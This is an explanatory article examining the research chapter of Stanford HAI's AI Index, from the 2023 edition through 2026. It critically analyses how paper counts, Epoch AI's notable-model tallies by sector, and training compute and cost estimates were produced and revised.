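# The research chapter of the 2023 AI Index and its finding that industry overtook academia in notable AI models

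## The report and its counts of research papers

The AI Index is an annual report on trends in artificial intelligence, published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Each edition collects statistics on research, technical performance, business, education, law and public opinion, many of them from outside providers. The sixth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, came out in April 2023. Its first takeaway was that companies had produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and universities only three. This finding comes from the chapter "Research and Development", which also counts research papers, but universities account for about three quarters of those and companies for about 7%.

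### Who makes the Index

The AI Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project. A steering committee of academics and people from industry directs the Index. In 2023 the co-directors were Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Other members included James Manyika of Google and Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs, who both held university posts as well. For the ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), Perrault and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California chair the committee, and Clark remains a member.

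Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent. Its *AI Index* web page lists "supporting partners" separately from the partners who supply data and research, and HAI asks readers for gifts on *Research and Development* (2026), the web page for the newest first chapter. Several committee members hold posts at firms whose output the chapter measures, but the counts of research papers came from a research centre at another university.

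Chapter 1 of the 2023 edition has four parts. The first covers publications and the second significant machine learning models, including their size, training compute and cost. The last two, both short, cover attendance at AI conferences and open-source AI software.

### Some terms

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* defines a model as a collection of parameters whose values a computer learns during training. GPT-4 is an example. A system is a program or product that uses AI, such as ChatGPT. In 2023 HAI used the two words more or less interchangeably. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion, and Google's PaLM (2022) had 540 billion.

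Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A footnote in the 2023 chapter describes FLOP as a measure of a device's performance. That description would fit operations per second, but the chapter's charts plot total operations.

A sector is the type of institution that a paper's or model's authors belong to. The sectors for papers are education, government, industry, nonprofit and other. State universities count as education and hospitals as nonprofit. Epoch AI, the research group that counted the models, has a separate class for collaborations between industry and academia. In the paper counts, these collaborations are counted once in each sector.

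### How CSET found the papers

The publication data in the 2023 edition came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. As Stanford HAI explains in the chapter's appendix, CSET first combined records from six sources: Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), arXiv and Papers With Code. Many papers appear in several of these, so CSET used publication metadata to match and merge the duplicates.

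CSET then identified which papers were about AI. For English-language papers published since 2010, it used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. The examples came from arXiv, a repository of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), where authors and editors tag each paper by subject. For Chinese-language papers, CSET searched for selected Chinese keywords, which it had not done for any earlier edition.

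The method targeted papers on the development or application of AI, so a hospital team's paper on using machine learning to read scans can count as much as a paper on a new kind of network. The classifier or keyword list determines which papers count as AI, and there is no independent list of all AI papers to check the results against.

CSET assigned a paper to every country and sector in which at least one author worked, though it could not identify every institution's sector. HAI stopped the series at 2021 because databases can take until the middle of a year to capture the previous year's papers.

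### What the 2023 edition reported

Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index reported about 200,000 AI papers for 2010 and 496,010 for 2021. Journal articles made up about 60% of the 2021 total, conference papers 17% and repository submissions 13%. The rest were theses, books and unidentified items. Between 2010 and 2021, journal output tripled and repository output grew almost 27 times. Conference papers peaked in 2019, then fell 20.4% to 85,094 in 2021, not far above the 75,592 of 2010.

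In 2021, China produced 39.8% of the world's AI journal articles, compared with 10.0% for the United States, and 26.2% of conference papers, compared with 17.2%. The United States led in repository publications, with 23.5% to China's 11.9%, and had done so since 2016. According to one of the chapter's highlights, China leads in "total AI journal, conference, and repository publications". This is true only of the three combined, for which the totals calculated from the chapter's shares are roughly 147,000 papers for China and 59,000 for the United States.

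Countries ranked differently by citations. The United States had 23.9% of citations to conference papers, against China's 22.0%, and 29.2% of citations to repository papers, against China's 21.0%. China led in citations to journal papers too. CSET had citation data for a little over 70% of its English-language AI papers and left the others out of this analysis, so the two-point gap in conference citations is weak evidence of a US lead.

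The chapter also covers papers with authors in more than one country. CSET counted one collaboration for each pair of countries on a paper, however many authors each country had. The United States and China collaborated more than any other pair, with 10,470 collaborations in 2021, about four times the 2010 figure and 2.5 times the figure for Britain and China. But their total grew by only 2.1% from 2020, or about 200 papers. This was the smallest annual growth since 2010, and HAI listed the slowdown among its highlights. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions have no series on cross-country collaboration, so the evidence for the slowdown is a single annual change in a dataset that CSET soon rebuilt.

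The education sector accounted for 75.23% of publications in 2021, nonprofits for 13.60%, industry for 7.21% and government for 3.74%. These sectors overlap, because papers written jointly by companies and universities count toward both industry and education. There were 12,856 such papers that year, 4.2 times as many as in 2010.

### The 2024 recount

A year later Stanford HAI published the series again, with one more year of data, and the totals had halved. The new edition gave about 88,000 papers for 2010 and 242,290 for 2022. It reported growth of 1.1% in the last year, which implies just under 240,000 papers for 2021, compared with 496,010 in the previous edition. HAI warned in a footnote that the sources and methods had changed and that the numbers "differ slightly" from the year before, which understates the change.

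The new count of conference papers for 2021 was 31,629, little more than a third of the old 85,094. The 2023 edition had shown a decline since 2019, but HAI now reported a "notable rise", from 22,727 papers in 2020 to 41,174 in 2022.

Autumn Toney, who prepared CSET's material for the 2024 edition, listed the changes in the appendix. CSET had replaced the classifier, dropped the CNKI and Dimensions databases, and added OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar. Microsoft Academic Graph is also missing from the new list, though the note on changes does not mention it. According to the appendix, CSET had also restricted the analysis to English-language papers, but the chapter's main text still refers to "English- and Chinese-language" publications. The appendix is more detailed than the main text and has nothing on Chinese keywords.

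The missing Chinese papers cannot account for the whole difference. Without the conference papers that the 2023 edition credits to China, about 63,000 remain for 2021, which is still twice the new figure. Removing all Chinese journal, conference and repository papers would leave the old total at roughly 350,000, while the new total is 240,000 and still includes English-language papers from China. The new classifier, the change of databases, or both must therefore have removed many papers from other countries. The appendix does not break down the fall by cause.

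The labels may partly explain the puzzling conference figures. In the 2024 edition a paper could have more than one publication type, and 232,670 of the 242,290 papers for 2022 were labelled "journal". That edition counted 5,070 preprints for 2022, while the 2023 edition counted 65,210 repository papers for 2021. Counts by subject changed about as much because CSET had also changed how it assigned fields of study, not because researchers had switched subjects on that scale in a year. Pattern recognition went from 59,360 papers for 2021 in the 2023 edition to 19,841 for 2022 in the 2024 edition, while machine learning went from 42,550 to 72,230.

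In both editions, the number of papers grew by a factor of about two and a half or a little more over the whole period, and universities produced most of them. The 2024 edition attributes 81.07% of 2022 papers to education and 7.89% to industry. CSET had changed the sources, the classifier and the register in which it looks up institutions, so this agreement is much stronger evidence than a repeat of the same method would be. The shares of the smaller sectors were less stable. The nonprofit share dropped from 13.60% to 2.62% between editions, probably in part because the new register sorts hospitals and institutes differently.

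### OpenAlex and the editions since

For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the Index team counted the papers itself. It took English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and kept only those OpenAlex files under computer science. It then ran a different program, the CSO Classifier, on their titles and abstracts. The classifier uses a map of about 15,000 computer science topics. It looks first for direct mentions of a topic, then for words close to it in meaning. Finally, it removes stray matches and adds broader topics.

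The result was about 102,000 papers in 2013 and 242,740 in 2023. HAI cautions that the method may undercount because it leaves out AI work in fields such as the social sciences. The previous edition's figure of 242,290 is similar only by coincidence, since it was for 2022, and the new series implies only about 203,000 papers for that year.

The team also found that OpenAlex's fields for publication type sometimes contradict each other, so it checked them against DBLP, a curated bibliography of computer science. After that check, conferences accounted for 34.3% of papers in 2023, or about 83,000, double the last figure from CSET. The Index does not reliably show whether the number of AI conference papers rose or fell around 2020.

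Stanford HAI kept the OpenAlex method for the 2026 edition and counted about 258,000 papers for 2024. The venue figures changed between copies of that edition, with journals given 62.8% of the papers in an early copy and 47% in a later one. The later figure fits the accompanying chart.

| Edition | Latest year | Method | AI papers that year | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | 2021 | CSET, English and Chinese | 496,010 | 75.2% | 7.2% |
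| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 2022 | CSET, new sources and classifier | 242,290 | 81.1% | 7.9% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | 2023 | OpenAlex, computer science only | 242,740 | 84.9% | 7.1% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | 2024 | OpenAlex, computer science only | 257,890 | 68.1% | 11.5% |

The rows of this table do not form a time series. The last row shows a higher share for companies and a much lower one for universities with no apparent change of method, but gaps in affiliation data may well have distorted these figures. Between the last two editions, the academic share of China's papers fell from 84.5% to 54.7% and the government share rose from 7.0% to 25.1%, which is faster than real institutions change. In the same year, the share of papers with no known country rose to 39.3%, which HAI thinks is likely due to metadata coverage. Country and sector both depend on authors' affiliations, so missing affiliations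 could affect both. These four editions support reporting a large academic majority, but not a rise in industry's share.

China also still leads in volume, with 23.2% of papers for 2023 to the United States' 9.2%. The newer data don't clearly show the American lead in citations. The OpenAlex editions combine all types of publication, and in those combined figures China has 22.6% of citations for 2023 and the United States has 13.0%.

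### The most-cited papers

A count of all papers gives a minor application the same weight as a result that changes the field. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI tried to measure influence more closely by examining the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. The team drew the 150 most-cited papers per year from OpenAlex, also consulted Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and cut the list to 100 through what it calls "careful review". It then sorted the papers by their authors' sectors.

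| Authors' sector | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia only | 34 | 27 | 42 |
| Industry only | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Industry and academia together | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| Other sectors and combinations | 18 | 17 | 26 |

(The column for 2022 adds up to 98, because HAI could not identify the sector of two papers.)

HAI's headline from this was that academia leads in highly cited research, and on the first two rows it does, in every year. But if the joint papers in the third row are added to industry's own, companies contributed to at least 48 of the top papers of 2021, 54 of those of 2022 and 32 of those of 2023. Industry's share of the most influential work was therefore several times its 7% share of all papers. Universities, counted the same way, contributed to at least 65, 62 and 67. Because so many of the top papers are joint work, which sector leads depends heavily on how those papers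 are counted.

Papers from industry alone fell from 19 to 7 in one year, and in the 2026 edition Stanford HAI reports six for 2024, with academia again in first place. These numbers are small, and the lists can still change as citations accumulate. Joint papers also fell in 2023, so a shift from industry-only to joint authorship can't fully explain the drop.

HAI attributes this to company laboratories publishing less often, or leaving more out when they do, as competition grows. That seems plausible, although the citation data aren't enough to confirm it. Some of the most-cited publications of 2023 were companies' reports on their own models, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Meta's on Llama 2. If the explanation is right, paper counts will increasingly understate company research, because they leave out models released without a paper.

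## The count of notable models: 32 from industry, three from academia

A count of papers cannot show who builds the most influential models, so Stanford HAI used a database that Epoch AI compiles by hand, with entries going back to the 1950s. HAI called these entries "significant machine learning systems" in 2023 and "notable models" in later editions.

### How Epoch AI selects models

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* gives the rules for entry. A model needs reliable documentation and an entry in every mandatory field. It must also have a component that learns, which rules out algorithms that people wrote out in full. It then counts as notable if it meets any one of four tests:

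- it improved on the best previous result on a recognised benchmark (a standard test of performance)
- it has more than 1,000 citations
- it has historical relevance
- it is in significant use.

In a newer description, Epoch AI mentions one million monthly active users as a threshold.

Anyone can check a citation count, but deciding which models are historically relevant and which benchmarks to recognise takes judgement. In applying its criteria, Epoch AI left out *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems*, which it considers historically significant, because the work is entirely theoretical and involved no trained model. It also left out *Scaling scaling laws with board games* because the paper had few citations, used small models and did not try to beat any record.

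Epoch AI's way of finding candidates also gives well-known companies an advantage. Its staff go through literature reviews, historical accounts, conference proceedings and the bibliographies of notable papers, and they take suggestions. They also look directly at "high-profile models from leading industry labs", while a university's model has to turn up in one of the other sources. Epoch AI describes the list as non-exhaustive, and in the 2026 edition Stanford HAI warns that it is "not a census".

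It is not entirely clear which criteria applied to the models of 2022. The main text of the 2023 chapter gives record performance, historical significance and citations as examples, while the appendix gives "importance, relevance, and uniqueness".

Epoch AI then assigns each model to a sector. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI defines industry as companies such as Google and OpenAI, and academia as universities such as Tsinghua and Oxford. Government covers state-affiliated bodies such as Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and research collectives are nonprofit research organisations such as the Allen Institute for AI. Collaborations between companies and universities have their own category, so they count toward neither sector's total.

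### The figures for 2022

Stanford HAI listed 38 models for 2022. Industry produced 32 of them (84%), academia three and research collectives two. One was a collaboration between industry and academia, and none came from nonprofits, which had their own category.

Language models made up 23 of the 38. Four were multimodal, meaning they handle more than one kind of data, three were for drawing, two each were for vision and speech, and one each was for games, text-to-video and "other". The remaining model, BaGuaLu, had no domain label. The headline finding therefore depends heavily on who builds language models, which take the most computing to train.

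By country, the United States had 16 models, the United Kingdom eight and China three. Canada and Germany had two each, and five other countries had one each. A model counts for every country in which at least one of its authors has an affiliation, so the numbers should add up to at least 38, but they add up to 36. HAI's chart has only ten bars and seems to leave out Sweden. Another chart shows eight Swedish authors for that year, and HAI's combined count for the European Union and the United Kingdom is 12, one more than the total of the British, German and French bars. Even with Sweden the sum would be 37, so at least one model had no country or belonged to another country missing from the chart.

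According to one of the chapter's highlights, American institutions produced 54% of the world's large language and multimodal models in 2022. But the chart behind this number shows the share of those models' *authors* who worked at American institutions, and it uses a separate list of models that the Index's steering committee picked by hand.

HAI also reported that academia released most of the significant models until 2014, when industry took over. Epoch AI could choose the database's 1990s models with hindsight, using historical accounts and decades of citations, but it had to judge the 2022 models within months. The year industry overtook academia is therefore less certain than the shift itself.

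### Models added after the count

The appendix of the 2023 edition dates the snapshot for the country analysis to 14 November 2022, but the sector chart cites only "Epoch, 2022". HAI may well have used the same snapshot for both, in which case the headline count leaves out nearly seven weeks of the year. Even if the snapshot was from the end of December, Epoch AI would have had little time to find and assess the year's models.

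The 2023 headline was based on well under half of the 2022 models that Epoch AI now considers notable. Stanford HAI's chart of how developers released their models shows 86 models for 2022 in the 2025 edition and 91 in the 2026 edition. Both charts leave out models without an access category, so the full totals may be higher.

Neither edition gives a new sector split for 2022. If Epoch AI has kept all 32 of industry's models, companies would need only 14 of the 53 additions to have a majority of the 91, and they probably do. Industry's share of the 2023 models rose from 57% in the first count to 60% a year later, when the database held more models, so those additions did not favour universities. The ratio of 32 to three is much less certain than industry's majority, because a few more academic models would change it greatly.

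Epoch AI also appears to remove models. The total for 2018 fell from 51 in the 2025 edition to 37 in the 2026 edition. HAI's chart in the 2025 edition credited Google with 187 models for 2014 to 2024, while the 2026 edition's figures imply 179 for the same years.

Early counts are least complete for the newest year. In the 2025 edition, HAI showed 61 models for 2024, down from 105 for 2023, and suggested that larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain the decline. A year later, the counts had risen to 98 for 2024 and 119 for 2023. This reduced the decline from 42% to 18%, so much of the drop HAI had tried to explain came from counting too soon.

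### The count in later editions

Each edition since 2023 has repeated the comparison for a new year. The table gives the figures as HAI first published them. It has a second row for 2025 because HAI revised that count within weeks.

| Models released in | Date of snapshot | Industry | Academia | Industry and academia together | Other | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 November 2022 (country analysis) | 32 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 84.2% |
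| 2023 | 1 January 2024 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 2 | 57.3% |
| 2024 | 17 March 2025 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 90.2% |
| 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 91.6% |
| 2025, revised | 22 April 2026 | 93 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 91.2% |

In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between the sectors had "slightly narrowed". In the printed figures, the difference had grown from 29 models to 36, but the ratio of industry to academic models had fallen from almost eleven to one to 3.4 to one. Industry's share then rose in a single year by an amount equal to a third of all models. These changes seem more likely to reflect Epoch AI's uneven coverage of different years than an unusually good 2023 for universities.

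Stanford HAI partly attributes academia's count of zero in 2024 to citation lag. A paper needs time to collect 1,000 citations, so a new model usually has to qualify by beating a record, attracting users or seeming historically important. Companies tend to release models with benchmark results and a large audience. An academic paper with a new design may not stand out until years later, when others have built on it. HAI therefore cautions that the zero means only that Epoch AI had not identified any notable academic models.

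The lag exists, but it can't explain the difference between 2023 and 2024. HAI took the 2023 snapshot on January 1, 2024, when the newest papers had hardly any citations, and it still contained 15 academic models. HAI waited two and a half months longer after the end of the year to take the 2024 snapshot, which contained none. Later tallies also show little sign of universities catching up. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the totals since 2014 rose from 25 to 26 for Stanford and from 22 to 26 for Tsinghua, and stayed at 25 for Carnegie Mellon. Tsinghua's four extra models match its entries for 2025. Removals could have offset some additions, so this is only weak evidence against a strong lag.

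Joint models make a bigger difference. In the edition that reports no academic model for 2024, HAI's chart of organisations lists two models each for MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. These must be among the five collaborations with industry, since no other category that includes universities had any models that year. If joint models count for both sides, industry still leads, though only by two to one for 2023. Companies contributed to 33 of the 38 models of 2022 and universities to four. For 2023 the figures are 72 and 36. For 2024, companies contributed to all 61 models and universities to five.

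The 2024 edition also includes data from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford community resource that tracks foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. For 2023, Stanford HAI counted 149 of these, with 108 from industry (72.5%) and 28 from academia (18.8%). In Epoch AI's database, academia's share that year was similar, at 17%, and industry's was smaller than in Ecosystem Graphs. Because the two lists have different rules for entry, industry's lead is unlikely to come only from Epoch AI's choices.

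None of these counts weights models by importance. Different versions from one developer can have separate entries, so a company that frequently releases new versions will have a higher count. In the first version of the 2026 edition, OpenAI had 19 models for 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

### South Korea's complaint and the revised figures for 2025

The first public correction of the count concerned South Korea's total. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reported that South Korea's science ministry had announced the country's third place in the new Index, with five notable models. The ministry then asked HAI to check again. Ten days after the report came out, the ministry said HAI would raise the number to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). The 2024 report had counted no notable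 Korean models, and the 2025 report had counted one.

DigitalToday (2026) lists the eight models. LG AI Research made four of them, and Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud made one each. Five came from a government project to develop Korean foundation models, so the ministry had its own interest in seeing them recognized. Still, the ministry's complaint fits a weakness that HAI had admitted a year earlier, when it wrote that Epoch AI might overlook releases from countries with less coverage and invited readers to report missing models.

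Besides adding three Korean models, HAI replaced the snapshot of 12 February 2026 with one of 22 April, the day before the ministry's announcement, and recalculated the figures. Copies of the 2026 edition therefore have different figures. The original gives the United States 50 models for 2025 and China 30. The revised edition and the chapter's web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), give them 59 and 35.

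New models alone probably don't explain these increases. The American count rose by nine while the total rose by only seven, from 95 to 102, and each new model can add at most one to the American count. In the original edition, the country figures add up to 89, so at least six of the 95 models had no country on the chart. In the revised edition, they add up to 107 for 102 models, as one would expect with some double counting. Someone probably filled in missing countries for models already in the database.

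The text did not quite keep up with the new numbers. The revised edition still reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but its charts show 102 for 2025 and 98 for 2024. (The figure for 2024 may be too low, because it covers only models with an access category.)

The revision barely changed the comparison of sectors, lowering industry's share from 91.6% to 91.2%. All eight of the Korean models came from companies. If the models Epoch AI misses in other countries also come from companies, better coverage abroad would do little to raise academia's share.

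South Korea does not want to depend on corrections in future. 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*, reported that the government was preparing to compile the results of Korean models and supply them to foreign evaluators. This could fill gaps, but it would also favour countries whose governments supply results, and comparisons between countries would depend partly on how well each country reports.

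### Another count, and what academic research contributes

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared the sectors by sorting 173 notable language and vision models from an earlier work according to whether their authors came from companies, universities or both. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020.

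A separate count for 2022 includes 25 models from industry teams and two from academic teams, a more lopsided ratio than HAI's. Academia still produced most of the models around 2012, which is consistent with industry overtaking it at about the time HAI gives.

This is probably not independent confirmation. The earlier work selected models with at least 1,000 citations, acceptance in the research community, record performance at release and use in large projects. These criteria are very close to Epoch AI's, so the two lists are likely to share many entries. Liang and colleagues also report a binomial test (p < 0.001) on the 27 models of 2022, but the test treats the models as random draws when they were picked by hand.

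Their analysis of papers is more informative, because it covers work that a count of models leaves out. Industry papers had more impact. Among papers from 2015, those by industry teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. Industry papers also scored 42% higher on a disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on.

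Academic papers were more novel than industry papers. Liang and colleagues measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references is, and in 2020 academic teams' median score on one such measure was 2.8 times that of industry teams. Each sector's advantages remained after the researchers controlled for field, team size, seniority and prestige. Joint teams had the most highly cited papers, but this lead disappeared after adjusting for team size and field. Working with academics did not make company research more novel.

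Unusual references are only a rough sign of new ideas, and a paper can combine distant fields without achieving much. But the result suggests that universities do a kind of research that a count of finished models misses. It is harder to tell how much of that research ends up in companies' models. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams disproportionately cite other industry teams, a pattern they call an "industry bubble", while academic teams cite both more evenly. If companies depended heavily on the newest academic ideas, their researchers would probably cite academic work more, although they may also pick up such ideas through the people their companies hire. The study covers papers only through 2020, so it cannot show whether universities kept their lead in novelty during the years when their share of notable models was smallest.

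## Estimates of training compute and cost

Stanford HAI says industry leads in notable models because state-of-the-art systems need large amounts of data, computing power and money, and companies have more of all three. The 2023 edition supports this with estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database and the Index team's own estimates of training cost. Developers seldom publish complete figures for either, so most of the numbers are calculations based on what they have disclosed.

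### How Epoch AI estimates compute

If a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI has three ways of estimating it, which Stanford HAI describes in the 2025 edition. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

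Epoch AI can also count the operations from the model's design and its training data. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes in training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³ in its GPT-3 paper, but it calculated that figure the same way, so the match confirms only the arithmetic.

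When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark results with those of models whose compute is known. This is probably the least reliable method, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of compute.

### Compute by sector

A chart in the 2023 edition plots training compute by sector for models from 1950 to 2022, on a logarithmic scale. Stanford HAI points to exponential growth over the previous five years but gives no averages or totals for the sectors. It concludes only that companies tend to have easier access to computing than universities do.

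The 2024 edition reports that AlexNet, an image-recognition model that researchers at the University of Toronto built in 2012, took an estimated 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Stanford HAI puts Google's Gemini Ultra (2023) at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100 million times as much.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, calculated the sector shares that HAI's chart lacks. They used a dataset of 650 notable models and called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic teams built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have dominated since 2017, and their share reached around 81% in 2022.

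That figure is close to industry's 84% of all notable models in HAI's count for the same year, but it is not independent confirmation, because the models and compute estimates came from Epoch AI's database and Besiroglu himself worked at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's usage criterion favours companies with large customer bases. To test whether this biased the result, Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only through wide use or prominent deployment, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. They also replaced the threshold of 1,000 citations with one relative to other papers from the same five years, which is fairer to recent work. Industry still had a large lead with these changes.

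Academic teams were least common among the developers of the largest models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but still used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

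Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This sample does not depend on Epoch AI's choice of models. Research groups with industry affiliations reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups. But only around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best academic teams, so a minority of well-equipped companies probably accounts for much of the gap.

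Academia's falling share may have causes besides a lack of computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more diverse and does not always need much computing power, while companies have a stronger commercial interest in refining large models. Some academics may prefer to work on other problems.

### How the Index team estimated costs in 2023

The team found enough information to estimate training costs for 23 of the 35 large language and multimodal models on the steering committee's list. It multiplied each model's chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours each one ran) by an hourly rental price.

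Stanford HAI used the developer's own figures for hardware and training time where it could. Otherwise it calculated the training time from the training compute and the chips' speed and utilization. Every paper that reported utilization gave a value between 30% and 50%, so Stanford HAI assumed 40% for the rest. For the price, it used the closest rate it could find for the developer. If it had quotes from before and after the training, it estimated the price at the time of training by assuming an exponential decline between them.

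HAI tagged each estimate as low, mid or high. It tagged PaLM's as high because the team used the public price of Google's chips, and Google's internal cost was probably lower. It tagged the estimate for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 as low because the model came out in July 2021, but the team used a January 2023 chip price of $0.55 an hour, and renting the chips had probably become cheaper by then.

GPT-3 shows how the calculation works. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia's V100 chips, which have a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, the training takes:

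3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 1.74 million chip-hours

HAI estimated GPT-3's training cost at $1.80 million, which implies a price of about $1.03 per chip-hour, though HAI did not publish the rate. At that price, training at 30% utilization would take 2.33 million chip-hours and cost $2.40 million, while training at 50% would take 1.40 million and cost $1.44 million. The utilization assumption alone could therefore make HAI's estimate a quarter too low or a quarter too high.

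HAI's estimates start at around $10,000. GPT-2 cost about $50,000 and PaLM $8.01 million, or 160 times as much. The highest estimate was $11.35 million, for Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia. BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 researchers from many countries, was estimated at $2.29 million. It was trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer in France, so this figure is what the computing would have cost to rent, not what anyone paid.

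The estimated cost of Google's Minerva, only $1.03 million, looks wrong at first sight. According to HAI, Minerva took roughly nine times as much compute as GPT-3, so each operation would have cost about one-sixteenth as much. The TPU v4 chips Google was using for PaLM at the time are only a little over twice as fast as the V100, so better hardware can't explain much of the difference.

The likely explanation is that Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text. The compute figure seems to include PaLM's original training, but the cost seems to cover only the extra training. HAI does not say so, but if this is right, building Minerva from scratch would have cost about $9 million at HAI's prices, and the chart mixes the cost of whole models with the cost of adapting an existing one.

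### The 2024 revision

For the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI worked with Epoch AI to estimate costs again. Of 138 large models released since September 2015, 48 had enough public information for an estimate.

The main change was in the prices. Epoch AI collected old Amazon, Microsoft and Google price lists from the Internet Archive. For each model, it looked for the developer's likely cloud provider and the price at about the time training began. It used the rate for three-year commitments, which is lower than the rate for short rentals. HAI also adjusted the results for inflation.

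The new estimates differed a lot from those in the 2023 edition. The estimated cost of GPT-3 rose from $1.80 million to $4.3 million and that of PaLM from $8.01 million to $12.4 million, while that of Megatron-Turing NLG fell from $11.35 million to $6.4 million. The estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG had been about 40% higher than the one for PaLM, but PaLM's was now almost twice as high.

HAI does not explain the changes model by model. If GPT-3's chip-hours stayed the same, the new estimate implies a price of about $2.48 an hour, 2.4 times the old one. Inflation was far too low to explain the increase, and a discount for long rentals would have reduced the price. Epoch AI must have found a much higher price for the chips in 2020, counted more chip-hours, or both. The discount may help explain the fall for Megatron-Turing NLG.

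These revisions suggest that an individual estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but errors of that size are too small to explain the rise in costs. HAI estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, about six and 15 times PaLM's revised cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, though that may include more than the final training run.

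### Renting and owning hardware

Rental prices are also an imperfect measure because most leading developers own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud provider. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore also estimates the cost of training on owned hardware. The study refines HAI's estimates, but it is not an independent check on them because its researchers worked at Epoch AI and Stanford and had a grant from the AI Index.

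They began with the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment. A developer can use these again after training, so the cost of a training run is only the value that the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% after one year. This gives:

hardware cost ≈ value of each chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

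A chip that depreciates by 0.14 orders of magnitude per year initially loses value at a rate of about 32% a year (0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32). If it is worth $10,000 when training begins, it therefore costs about $0.37 per hour of training ($3,200 ÷ 8,760 hours). The researchers then added the cost of electricity.

On average, the rental method gave costs about twice as high as the owned-hardware method. The owned-hardware estimate for GPT-4 was $40 million, about half of HAI's figure. For Gemini Ultra it was $30 million, less than a sixth of HAI's. Gemini Ultra's estimated cost is therefore much higher than GPT-4's at rental prices but somewhat lower on owned hardware.

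The estimate for Gemini Ultra is also especially uncertain. Google trained it on its own TPU chips, which it rents out but does not sell, so they have no purchase price. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 and an open-market price of $12,119 for an equivalent chip. They used $5,176, roughly the geometric mean of the two.

The finding that costs are rising fast is much more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model, because the growth rate depends less on the method. Among models that were in the top ten for training compute at their release, costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 when estimated for owned hardware (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 a year at rental prices. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the owned-hardware figure to about 3.

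The owned-hardware estimate is closer to what a company like Google spends on a training run. A university without its own cluster would have to pay roughly the rental price or buy the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times their estimate for the training run.

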